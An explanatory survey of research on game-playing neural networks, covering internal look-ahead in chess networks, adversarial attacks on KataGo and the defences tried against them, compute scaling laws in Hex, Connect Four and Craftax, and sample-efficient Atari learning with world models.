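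Leela's network may find the winning move and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) works out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 similar puzzles that the network solved. On the puzzles it failed, the network still showed the usual signs of look-ahead, and almost half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

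The later layers had shifted toward safer moves. In a broader set of puzzles, 57 percent of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of the puzzles the network solved. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken the preference for safety, the network recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. The later layers still improve play overall, since the last three raise the network's rating from 1,117 to 2,268 in the researchers' own tournament. A preference for safety is presumably right in most positions, because most sacrifices are mistakes. Leela's network therefore combines look-ahead with general habits, which override a correct calculation in some positions.

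### Planning compressed into a network

Leela and AlphaZero learned from their own searches. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a network could learn from another program's searches. The DeepMind team had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the chess website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, a computation that would have taken one processor about 24 years. The team then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the network rates every legal move and the program plays the one rated highest.

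The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which the team describes as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6 percent for AlphaZero using 400 simulations a move. Memorization cannot explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33 percent of the positions were in the training data.

However, its Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299. The team suggests several possible reasons, including differences between the two groups of players and tactical mistakes that programs punish more reliably than people do. In the team's own tournament, the network was rated 412 points below the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data. Under the Elo formula, Stockfish at that setting would be expected to score about 91 percent against the network.

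Some of the network's weaknesses came from evaluating each position separately. It received the current board but not the earlier moves, so it could not detect that a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. In completely winning positions, many moves scored close to 100 percent, and the program could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million weights could have forced checkmate in three moves but started a line that needed five. The team added a rule to reduce repetitions and let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were winning, so the rating of 2895 partly reflects outside help.

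These results show that training can give a network that runs once per move much of the benefit of planning. Jenner and colleagues note that this network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, and may also have learned to look ahead internally. However, each run has a fixed number of layers, so the network cannot compute for longer in a difficult position, as a search can. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would close the remaining gap to Stockfish.

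### How a weak program beats KataGo

The case against strategic understanding comes mainly from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's.

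The attacking program loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations a move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. The program still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million simulations a move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring. More search helps somewhat, but the search relies on the network's evaluations, which are wrong until the capture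 is very close.

A person can use the attacking program's method without a computer's help. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned it from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert could win even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since used the method against several other strong Go programs. The attacking program did have the advantage of practising against an exact copy of its opponent, and a human champion might also lose to someone who had prepared that way for months. But these results show that the weakness is simple enough for a person to understand and is common to programs from different developers.

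### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program can have a superhuman rating and still lose to a weak opponent because a rating averages over the opponents that the program happens to meet. If W(o) is its chance of beating opponent o, and p(o) is the share of its games against that opponent, then

average strength = Σ p(o) × W(o)

worst-case strength = the smallest W(o) over all possible opponents

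Suppose a program wins 99 percent of its games against ordinary opponents and 3 percent against an opponent that uses the ring attack. If it meets the attacker once in 100,000 games, its average win rate is 98.999 percent, and nobody would notice the weakness from its results. An opponent who knows about the weakness can exploit it in every game, which reduces the program's win rate to 3 percent.

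Self-play can leave such gaps because the program trains mainly against opponents that misjudge the same positions. If both sides evaluate a ring as safe, neither tends to attack it, so few training games show a ring being captured and the error goes uncorrected. In theory, idealized forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only a tiny fraction of possible games.

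The results also form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors: amateurs beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. KataGo's losses show that such cycles can persist even when one player is superhuman, although some researchers had argued that they become less important at high levels of skill.

### The defences that researchers tried

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with rings. They later added more positions and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The new networks became almost immune to the original attacking program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether this defence and two others could withstand new attacks.

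In the second defence, the team trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, so that the defender faced a series of different attacks. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from neighboring points and builds up to larger areas layer by layer. One hypothesis was that such a network learns a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails for large rings. The team therefore trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against professional players.

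New attacks worked against all three defences:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (December 2023 network) | A trick without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training from ring positions (May 2024 network) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
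| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers also took less compute to train than the networks they played against. The attacker that used the two-stone trick needed 6 percent as much training compute as the KataGo network it beat. Against the defender from the nine rounds, the long-ring attacker needed less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute, and the attacker that won 42 percent of its games needed 26 percent.

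The defences made attacks harder. The long-ring attacker's win rate fell from 81 percent to 4 percent when the defender used 4,096 simulations instead of 512. Blocking any one known attack also took fairly few resources. But protection against one ring did not extend reliably to slightly different ones, even though people find them all about equally easy to handle.

The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest training against more varied opponents, similar to AlphaStar's league, but did not test whether this would remove the weakness.

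### In what sense is the play strategic?

The chess studies rule out the simplest version of the claim that these networks only match patterns. Leela's network uses information about future moves to choose its current one, and AlphaZero's computes features, such as king safety, whose effects may appear only many moves later. If strategic play means weighing the future consequences of a move, these networks play strategically in at least some positions. How often they do so is unclear, and Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favor look-ahead to an unusual degree.

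Strategic play can also mean understanding why a plan works well enough to apply the reasoning in an unfamiliar position. The Go results are strong evidence that the networks lack this understanding. A ring of stones is captured under the same rule as any other group, and KataGo's search applies that rule perfectly, but its network did not learn to judge the danger to rings in general. A novice can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation, whereas KataGo had trained on examples of it for 17 months by May 2024 and still lost most of its games to a new version of the attack.

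## Can playing strength be predicted from training compute?

Researchers can predict playing strength from training compute fairly well for a given game and training method. They predict average strength, which is what Elo measures, so their predictions would not reveal a weakness like KataGo's. The predictions also depend on the opponents used for rating, and a formula fitted to one game can be far off for another.

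### Hex on larger and larger boards

Jones chose Hex because changing the board size is an easy way to make the game harder, and trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units. Including copies saved during training, there were 2,800 programs, which Jones rated by having them play about 700 million games. The best programs played about evenly with MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and Jones used those games to set the rating of perfect play at zero. All the training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time.

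For each board size, Jones recorded the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. With very little compute, no network beat random play. Beyond a certain point, the best rating rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, until it levelled off at perfect play. The formula for the rising part is

Elo = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × b − 4,400

where C is the training compute in FLOP and b is the width of the board in cells. Ten times as much compute adds 510 points, which Jones rounds to 500. Each extra cell of width lowers the rating by 430 points, and recovering them takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much compute.

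Setting Elo to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play:

log10(C) = (430 × b + 4,400)/510

On a 9×9 board, the base-10 logarithm of the training FLOP needed for perfect play is 8,270/510, or 16.2, which corresponds to about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. KataGo's training used more than 100,000 times as much compute.

In summarizing the fitted formula, Jones writes that each step in board size widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 Elo and quadruples the compute a network needs to start beating random play, but the formula itself gives about 270 Elo and a factor of two. The 270 Elo figure is more plausible because it implies a total gap of about 1,860 Elo on a 9×9 board, close to the 2,000 Elo that Jones mentions elsewhere.

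Jones also tested whether results on small boards predict results on large ones, by fitting the formula only to the smaller boards and using it to predict results on the larger ones. The error shrank roughly exponentially as the fit included more board sizes. Strength also rose smoothly, without the sudden jumps that might have shown that a network had learned some key idea. Experiments on small boards alone would therefore have given good predictions for 9×9.

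Jones did not study 11×11 boards, but the formula can be extrapolated to estimate the training compute needed for perfect play on them. The base-10 logarithm of the compute is (430 × 11 + 4,400)/510 = 17.9, which gives 8 × 10^17 FLOP, about 49 times as much as for 9×9. A 9×9 network trains in three hours on one graphics card, so if training time grew in proportion to compute, an 11×11 network would take about six days.

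This extrapolation would be hard to check because MoHex does not play perfectly on boards larger than 9×9, so there would be no perfect opponent to compare the network with. The estimate also depends on how Jones calculated the ratings. In a second analysis, Jones rated every program only by its games against one top program, and the fitted slope rose from 510 to 600 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. The table shows the compute needed for perfect play according to each fit.

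| Board | Rated against all programs (FLOP) | Rated against one top program (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 7 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^12 |
| 7×7 | 3 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 9×9 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 4.8 × 10^16 |
| 11×11 (extrapolated) | 8 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^18 |

The two fits nearly agree on small boards but differ by a factor of three at 9×9 and almost six at 11×11. Jones's second set of ratings was noisier, so the first fit is probably better, but a forecast for 11×11 would still have to allow for being several times too high or too low.

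### The player who draws the highest number

In Hex, a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of their games. Jones points out that the same result holds in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 100 numbers and the other 200, each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins with probability 200/300. Fogelson and colleagues explain playing strength with a lottery in which each player's number of tickets equals its strength. This lottery matches Jones's game if strength is proportional to compute.

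Jones suggests that a Hex program might in effect have a pool of strategies that grows in proportion to its compute, and that the program with the better strategy wins. But Jones had no direct evidence for this idea and treated its agreement with the results as a lucky coincidence for the time being.

The agreement is only approximate. If strength were exactly proportional to compute, each tenfold increase would add 400 Elo points. The fitted slope of 510 means strength grows as compute to the power 1.3, so a program with twice the compute wins 71 percent of games, and one with ten times the compute wins 95 percent instead of 91. The difference is much larger in Connect Four, where doubling compute gives a win rate of only about 59 percent. The lottery is a good way to remember the Hex result, but it does not explain game-playing networks in general.

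### Ten times the training for a fifteenth of the search

All of these ratings came from programs that used 64 search steps per move. Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 steps on the 9×9 board and found that more training can make up for less search, and vice versa. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about one fifteenth of the inference compute.

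Suppose one Hex program takes 10^15 FLOP to train and 1.5 × 10^8 FLOP to choose a move. By Jones's rule, a program trained with 10^16 FLOP would need only 10^7 FLOP per move to match it. The second program uses 9 × 10^15 FLOP more in training and saves 1.4 × 10^8 FLOP on every move, so it uses less total compute only after about 64 million moves. For a program that will play only a few thousand games, extra search takes far less compute than extra training.

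Jones had expected that improving play would take much less inference compute than training compute, and was surprised that only ten times the training could save so much inference compute. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all positions.

Training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other only within limits. Once a program searches only one step, more training cannot reduce its inference compute any further. Each network's rating also levels off as its search grows, as it did for Braun's chess network, so a weak network cannot reach an arbitrarily high rating just by searching longer.

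### Connect Four, Pentago and the best size of network

A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a large network that trains on few games and a small one that trains on many. Neumann and Gros worked out the best choice for Connect Four and Pentago. They trained AlphaZero programs with layers between 4 and 256 units wide and repeated each training run six times. They rated 1,326 programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

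They measured two power laws. When every network trained for long enough that compute was not the limit, playing strength γ grew with the number of weights N:

γ ∝ N^0.88 in Connect Four, and N^0.87 in Pentago

When compute was limited and each budget went to the best network size for it, strength grew with training compute C:

γ ∝ C^0.55 in both games

An exponent of 0.55 corresponds to 0.55 × 400, or 220, Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. Combining the two laws gives the best network size for a given compute budget. If strength grows both as N^0.88 with network size N and as C^0.55 with compute C, then N has to grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. The best network sizes in the experiment fitted this prediction well. With ten times the compute, the best network would therefore be about 4.2 times as large and trained on about 2.4 times as many positions.

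This also means that training should stop early. The best program for a given compute budget was still improving quickly when its training ended, and a smaller network trained until it stopped improving would have been weaker. By this standard, the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks were up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them. Neumann and Gros treat this comparison cautiously because Go and chess are much larger games and DeepMind used a different type of network. The law also leaves out an advantage of small networks, which can search more positions in the same thinking time.

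Neumann and Gros checked whether the straight lines came from programs that had all learned similar habits by playing in the same way. They rated the Connect Four programs again using only games against versions of a perfect solver weakened with added randomness. The exponent for network size was almost the same as before.

Researchers usually predict a language model's loss, which measures its error on new text, but a similar measure did not predict playing strength in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros calculated their networks' error on random positions that the solver had labelled with the correct result and the best moves. As the networks grew, the error in the predicted result first fell and then rose, although the larger networks played better. Some mistakes lose far more games than others, and an average over random positions does not show which mistakes a network still makes.

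Neumann and Gros suggested that whole classes of games might share the same exponents, because the exponents for two quite different games were nearly equal. The evidence since then is weak. In Oware, an African board game in which players capture seeds, they measured exponents of 0.75 for network size and 0.37 for compute, but training was too short and the largest networks failed to learn properly. Jones's Hex results correspond to a compute exponent of 1.3, more than twice the value for Connect Four. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, which may come from the games themselves or from Jones varying the number of layers as well as their width.

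### Common positions first

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros tested whether playing strength follows a power law for a reason that other researchers had proposed for language models. The explanation is based on Zipf's law, under which the second most common word in a long text occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Suppose the skills a network needs follow a similar pattern, the network learns the most often needed skills first, and a network twice as large has room for twice as many. Each increase in size then adds skills that are rarer and matter less, and the resulting improvement follows a power law.

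Board positions follow Zipf's law too. If a game offers seven moves each turn and players choose at random, the starting position occurs in every game, each of the 7 positions after one move occurs in 1/7 of games, and each of the 49 positions after two moves occurs in 1/49. A position's frequency is therefore roughly one divided by its rank. In games played by the Connect Four and Pentago programs, frequency was inversely proportional to rank raised to a power between 0.8 and 1.0. Random play gave a similar pattern, so the cause is mainly the game's branching, not the players' strategy.

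The networks' errors also fitted the explanation. Their estimates became steadily less accurate as positions became rarer, though larger networks were more accurate on common and rare positions alike. This happened even though the common positions are mostly openings, which are the hardest to calculate because the whole game is still ahead. A conventional solver takes exponentially longer on them than on rare positions.

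To test whether the frequencies affect the scaling law, Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the trained programs chose their moves. This changed how often each position occurred, and the exponent for network size changed with it, even in a range where the move the programs rated best stayed the same. The relation was not linear, as the theory for language models predicts it should be. The networks' errors also grew gradually with frequency rank, whereas in the theory each skill is either learned or not. Neumann and Gros used positions as a stand-in for skills, though one skill surely covers many positions. They conclude that no full theory yet connects how often positions occur to Elo ratings.

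The same idea may explain why larger networks sometimes play worse. In Oware and checkers, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Players in both games remove pieces until few are left, so different matches often end in the same small set of nearly empty boards. These late positions are among the most common in training, but they matter little because even a short search can solve them.

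In Oware, the largest networks were more accurate than smaller ones on late positions but less accurate on openings. The largest network's estimates for openings improved early in training and then got worse, while its estimates for late positions kept improving. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgot the openings as it learned more endings. Openings are easier to forget because their apparent value shifts whenever the program's later play improves, while the correct value of an ending never changes.

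The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Leaving all late positions out of the training data did not solve the problem, and the pattern was harder to see in checkers. In their earlier study, Neumann and Gros instead suspected the way the program encoded the Oware board as whole numbers. Whatever the cause, a developer could not have predicted the reversal from the results of small networks.

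### Games that have only a score

Elo needs two players, but many video games have one player and a score. Scores can rise unevenly with skill. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a spaceship shooting game. A player gets 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. A network has to learn to aim and dodge before it can average 5 or 10 points, but then needs little more skill to average 15 or 20. A graph of score against compute is therefore flat in some places and steep in others.

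Intrinsic performance measures skill in units of compute. A network's intrinsic performance is the least training compute needed to match its score, using the same training method and a network of any size. Suppose that averaging 10 points takes at least 10^15 FLOP, and averaging 20 takes at least 2 × 10^15. A network that averages 20 then has twice the intrinsic performance of one that averages 10, however much compute its own training took.

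On this scale the results became regular. If I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of weights and E is the number of steps of play in training, then

I^(−β) = (N0/N)^a + (E0/E)^b

where β, a, b, N0 and E0 are constants fitted separately for each game. If the network is very small, the first term on the right is much larger than the second, and more practice hardly helps. If the network has had little practice, the second term is larger, and more weights hardly help. The best use of compute keeps the two in balance.

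Hilton and colleagues fitted this law to three video games including StarPilot, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a simple handwritten-digit recognition task. The best network size grew as compute raised to a power of 0.40 to 0.65 in the three video games, about 0.76 in Dota 2, and 0.66 to 0.80 in the digit task. They doubt the exact values, partly because they used a single training run for many compute budgets instead of tuning a separate run for each. Careful measurement might give about 0.5 for every task, close to the figure for language models.

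The amount of practice needed differed far more between tasks than the exponents did. A network of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training in Dota 2 as in the digit task to make the best use of compute. One likely reason is the delay between an action and its reward. In the digit task, Hilton and colleagues varied how many earlier answers shared the credit for each reward, and the number of samples needed to reach 99 percent accuracy rose roughly linearly with that number. A long game can therefore take far more practice than a short one even if both follow power laws with the same exponents.

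Developers can use intrinsic performance to choose a network size for ten times their current compute, but not to predict how well that network will play, because nobody knows which score corresponds to a level of compute that no network has yet used. For Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues could instead use a rating similar to Elo, which followed the scaling law closely except at the highest ratings, where the programs may have been approaching a limit.

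Researchers have since obtained similar results with value-based RL, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each possible action. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) used small experiments to predict the results of larger ones. Value-based methods can train repeatedly on stored experience, and *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) gives rules for dividing compute between a larger network and more training on each piece of data. The first study used fairly small networks and left tests across several orders of magnitude of compute to future work.

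### Google DeepMind's predictions for 100 times the compute

A formula that fits existing results can still fail on new ones. Jones tested predictions for larger boards, but most earlier researchers did not train much larger networks to see whether the fitted law held. In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test on two single-player games, StarPilot and the much harder Craftax, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*.

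Craftax is a survival game that generates a new world each time it is played. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes nine floors of caves and dungeons, where the player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights 19 kinds of creatures. The player can complete 65 achievements, each worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on difficulty. One of the game's developers, who knew its rules well and could pause to think, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run.

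Zheng and colleagues first had to convert scores into Elo ratings. They set aside 1,024 generated levels and had every trained network play all of them. For each pair of networks, they counted each level as a win for the network that scored higher, or as half a win for each if the scores were equal. They then calculated standard Elo ratings from these comparisons, with random play set at zero. Beating a score of 20 with a 21 counts the same as beating it with a 40, so the rating depends on how often one network outscores another, not on how many points the game's designers assigned to each success.

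The team then ran thousands of small experiments to find the best settings and network sizes for training budgets up to 10^17 FLOP. The results gave these laws:

StarPilot: Elo = 241 × log10(C) − 3,186

Craftax: Elo = 224 × log10(C) − 1,987

The team fitted both to budgets between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, then trained networks with 10 and 100 times the largest of these budgets.

| Game | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate (percentage points) |
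|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 | 5.8 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 | 6.4 |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 | 11.3 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 | 11.4 |

The last column shows how far the error would shift the result of a match between equal players. At 10^18 FLOP, the prediction was too high for StarPilot and too low for Craftax. At 10^19 FLOP, both networks were rated about 80 points lower than predicted, so each would be expected to score about 39 percent against a network with the predicted rating.

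These are good predictions for a hundredfold increase, but the shortfall is larger when expressed in compute. The law predicts a gain of 224 points per tenfold increase, so 81 points correspond to a factor of 2.3 in compute. The Craftax network was therefore only as strong as the law predicted for less than half the compute it used. It gained only 98 points over the last tenfold increase. This may be the start of a slowdown, but the team compared many network sizes at 10^18 FLOP and trained only one at 10^19, so another size might have done better.

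The laws also helped in choosing settings such as network size. At 10^18 FLOP, the predicted best size for Craftax was within 3 percent of the actual best. For StarPilot the prediction was 31 percent too large, but this lowered playing strength by only 8 Elo points. The best network size, measured in computation per frame, grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax.

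The largest Craftax network scored 54.0 percent of the maximum, while the previous best published result was 20.6 percent. It trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier program. Craftax's designers played at five steps a second, and at that rate 135 billion frames would take about 850 years of continuous play. The team was trying to make the best use of compute, and the record is not evidence of the method's sample efficiency.

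Raw scores gave much worse predictions. In StarPilot, a straight line through the average scores fitted the small experiments well but missed the larger ones by more than the Elo law did. In Craftax, a straight line did not fit even the small experiments, and the error at 10^18 FLOP was very large. When a Craftax network learns to enter the dungeon, it gains access to achievements worth several points each, so its score jumps. Its Elo rating changes less abruptly, because networks that had not learned this were already losing to it on many of the levels.

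### When the smaller network wins

Even in Craftax, the best network size did not always grow with compute. Zheng and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller network at several budgets below the range of the fitted Elo law. The larger network was better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller one at 3 × 10^14, and the larger one again at 10^15.

They think the cause is a detail of the game's rules. On most floors, a player has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the way down, but on the first floor the way is open from the start. Networks learn to fight first because fighting is easier to learn than finding the dungeon entrance, which is surrounded by stone in the middle of a mountain. When they later learn to enter the dungeon, which is worth more, they stop fighting on the first floor because it is no longer necessary. Records of the achievements show this change at about 3 × 10^14 FLOP.

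Zheng and colleagues conjecture that a network needs more weights to add a skill, but not to replace one skill with another. When it replaces skills, a smaller network would have the advantage because it uses less computation per frame and so gets more practice from the same budget. The achievement records support this conjecture, but the researchers did not test it directly, for example by blocking the way down from the first floor.

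*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) had described a similar problem in RL more generally. A network that learns from fixed data is trained on examples of every skill throughout. In RL, the network's own behavior determines its training data, so when it improves at one skill, it uses that skill more often and gets less practice at the others. It may then learn one skill at a time, with long stretches of little progress in between, even if learning several together would be faster.

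For this reason, Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law applies to every RL task. The location of a door and the number of points for opening it can change which network is best, and the same door might affect a different training algorithm differently. They tested only one algorithm, which uses no search and no learned model of the game. Their laws for Craftax also cover only budgets above those where the smaller network won. If networks change skills in a similar way at some higher budget, the existing laws will not predict it.

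### Why slopes from different leagues do not compare

It is tempting to rank games by how much a tenfold increase in compute adds to a program's rating:

| Study | Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Opponents used for rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 510 | All trained programs |
| Jones | Hex | 600 | One top program |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four | 220 | All trained programs |
| Neumann and Gros | Pentago | 220 | All trained programs |
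| Zheng and colleagues | StarPilot | 241 | All trained networks, by score |
| Zheng and colleagues | Craftax | 224 | All trained networks, by score |

The two rows for Hex describe the same programs, so the choice of opponents alone changed the slope by 18 percent. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) points out that many different sets of results lead to identical Elo ratings. A rating reduces a program's results against all opponents to one number, which loses some information whenever the results do not fit the Elo formula exactly.

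In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), player A beats B in 55 percent of games, B beats C in 52 percent, and A beats C in 90 percent. By the Elo formula, the first two results put A 35 points above B and B 14 points above C, so A should be 49 points above C, but the direct games between A and C imply a gap of 382 points. The rating gap between A and C therefore depends on how many games each pair plays, and adding near-copies of one player can shift it. If A had ten times C's training compute, the measured slope could be anywhere between 49 and 382 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute.

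Chance also narrows the measured gap in strength between programs. A program that wins 90 percent of its games against a weaker one is rated 382 points higher. If a coin toss decided half of the games, it would win 70 percent, and the gap would shrink to 147 points although neither program had changed. Neumann and Gros kept the randomness in their test matches low for this reason. In StarPilot and Craftax, luck may decide which of two similar networks scores higher on a level, and this would make the slopes smaller than in a game of pure skill.

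The studies also count different kinds of compute. In Connect Four, nearly all of it goes into searching for moves during self-play, whereas the networks of Zheng and colleagues do not search. The nearly equal slopes for Connect Four and Craftax are therefore a coincidence and do not mean that networks learn the two games equally fast.

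## How little experience does a machine need to learn an unfamiliar game?

The best Craftax network trained on about 850 years of play. Other researchers strictly limit how much experience a learner gets. Some train a network from random weights on about two hours of play. Others give a new game to a pretrained language model with fixed weights, which has to work out the rules as it plays.

### Two hours of Atari

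The usual test for networks that start with no prior training is Atari 100k, which Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. A network learns each of 26 Atari games separately, with 100,000 decisions per game. Each decision lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so this amounts to 1.85 hours of play per game. The human reference scores come from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. DeepMind's 2015 Atari network used about 38 days of play per game.

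Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a common scale:

normalized score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

On the normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 1. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, random play gets 1.7 points and the tester got 30.5. A program that gets 400 points therefore has a normalized score of (400 − 1.7)/(30.5 − 1.7), or nearly 14.

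### Learning a model of the game

Where AlphaZero's search relies on the exact rules, DeepMind's MuZero learns a substitute for them, a world model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero has three learned functions:

s = h(screen)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

The first function turns recent screens into a list of numbers, s, that summarizes the situation. The second, g, takes s and an action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next summary s′. The third gives move probabilities p and a value v, like AlphaGo Zero's network. The search looks ahead by applying g repeatedly, without interacting with the real game.

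Training takes a short stretch of real play, feeds the first screen to h, and applies g to the actions the program took. It then adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities. The summary does not have to resemble the screen, so the network can ignore a moving background that never affects the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, but it was not sample-efficient. Its best-known Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play. When it was limited to 100,000 decisions, its median normalized score was 0.23.

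In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) identified a shortage of training signal as one cause, because rewards are too rare in two hours of play to teach an accurate world model. Their program, EfficientZero, also compares the predicted summary s′ with the one that h computes from the real next screen. Every decision then provides a training signal, whether or not the player scored, much as ownership targets did for KataGo. The median score rose to 1.09.

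MuZero uses its world model to search before each move, whereas Dreamer, another line of programs, uses its model for training and then acts without searching. Dreamer's model predicts about 15 steps ahead, and a second network learns from these imagined sequences which actions lead to reward. In *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. The program learned without human examples to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long chain of steps. A successor, Dreamer 4, collected diamonds after training only on recorded play and inside its own model.

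*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the search method to robot-style control, where an action is a continuous quantity such as a force. In the paper's tests, the program beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks. The table gives its Atari 100k results beside those of other programs.

| Program | Mean normalized score | Median normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.56 | 0.23 |
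| DreamerV3 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| EfficientZero | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

The mean makes EfficientZero V2 look more consistently superhuman than it is. Breakout alone, where it gets about 400 points, accounts for more than a fifth of the mean. It scores below the human tester in roughly two fifths of the games. In Seaquest, it gets about 2,000 points to the tester's 42,000. It does hardly better than random play in Private Eye, where a detective searches many screens for a few valuable objects. A program that never finds one in two hours of play has no reward to learn from. A better world model would not help much, because it can only predict parts of the game that the program has visited.

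### Why old experience can be used three hundred times

Programs that learn a game from little experience depend on reusing it, although OpenAI Five learned more slowly when it reused its own. EfficientZero's published settings specify 120,000 weight updates, each on 256 stretches of stored play. The store holds only 100,000 decisions, so each decision begins a training stretch about 300 times on average.

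The difference is in how the programs obtain their training targets. OpenAI Five's algorithm assumes that its data come from something close to the current network, so old games soon become misleading. EfficientZero searches old positions again with the latest network to get new targets, so the network can still learn something new from a fifth visit to the same position.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presented BBF, which reuses experience without search or imagined play. BBF updates its weights eight times for every decision in the game. Training this heavily on so little data tends to leave a network unable to learn further, so BBF partly resets its weights at intervals and relearns from the stored experience. Its median score is lower than EfficientZero V2's, but the result shows that a large part of the reduction in experience needed comes from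 training repeatedly on the same data.

All of this repetition takes computation. Each stretch in EfficientZero covers six positions, and for almost all of them the program runs a new search of 50 simulations. That comes to

120,000 × 256 × 6 × 50 = 9.2 × 10^9

imagined moves, or about 92,000 for every real one. At 15 decisions a second, a player would need 19 years to make that many.

### Do imagined games count?

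Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the games a network imagines should also count as experience. If a network needs 19 years of play to learn what a person learns in two hours, it seems odd to call them equally efficient learners just because most of that play was simulated inside the network. On this view, simulation makes practice easier to provide but doesn't make the learning algorithm any faster.

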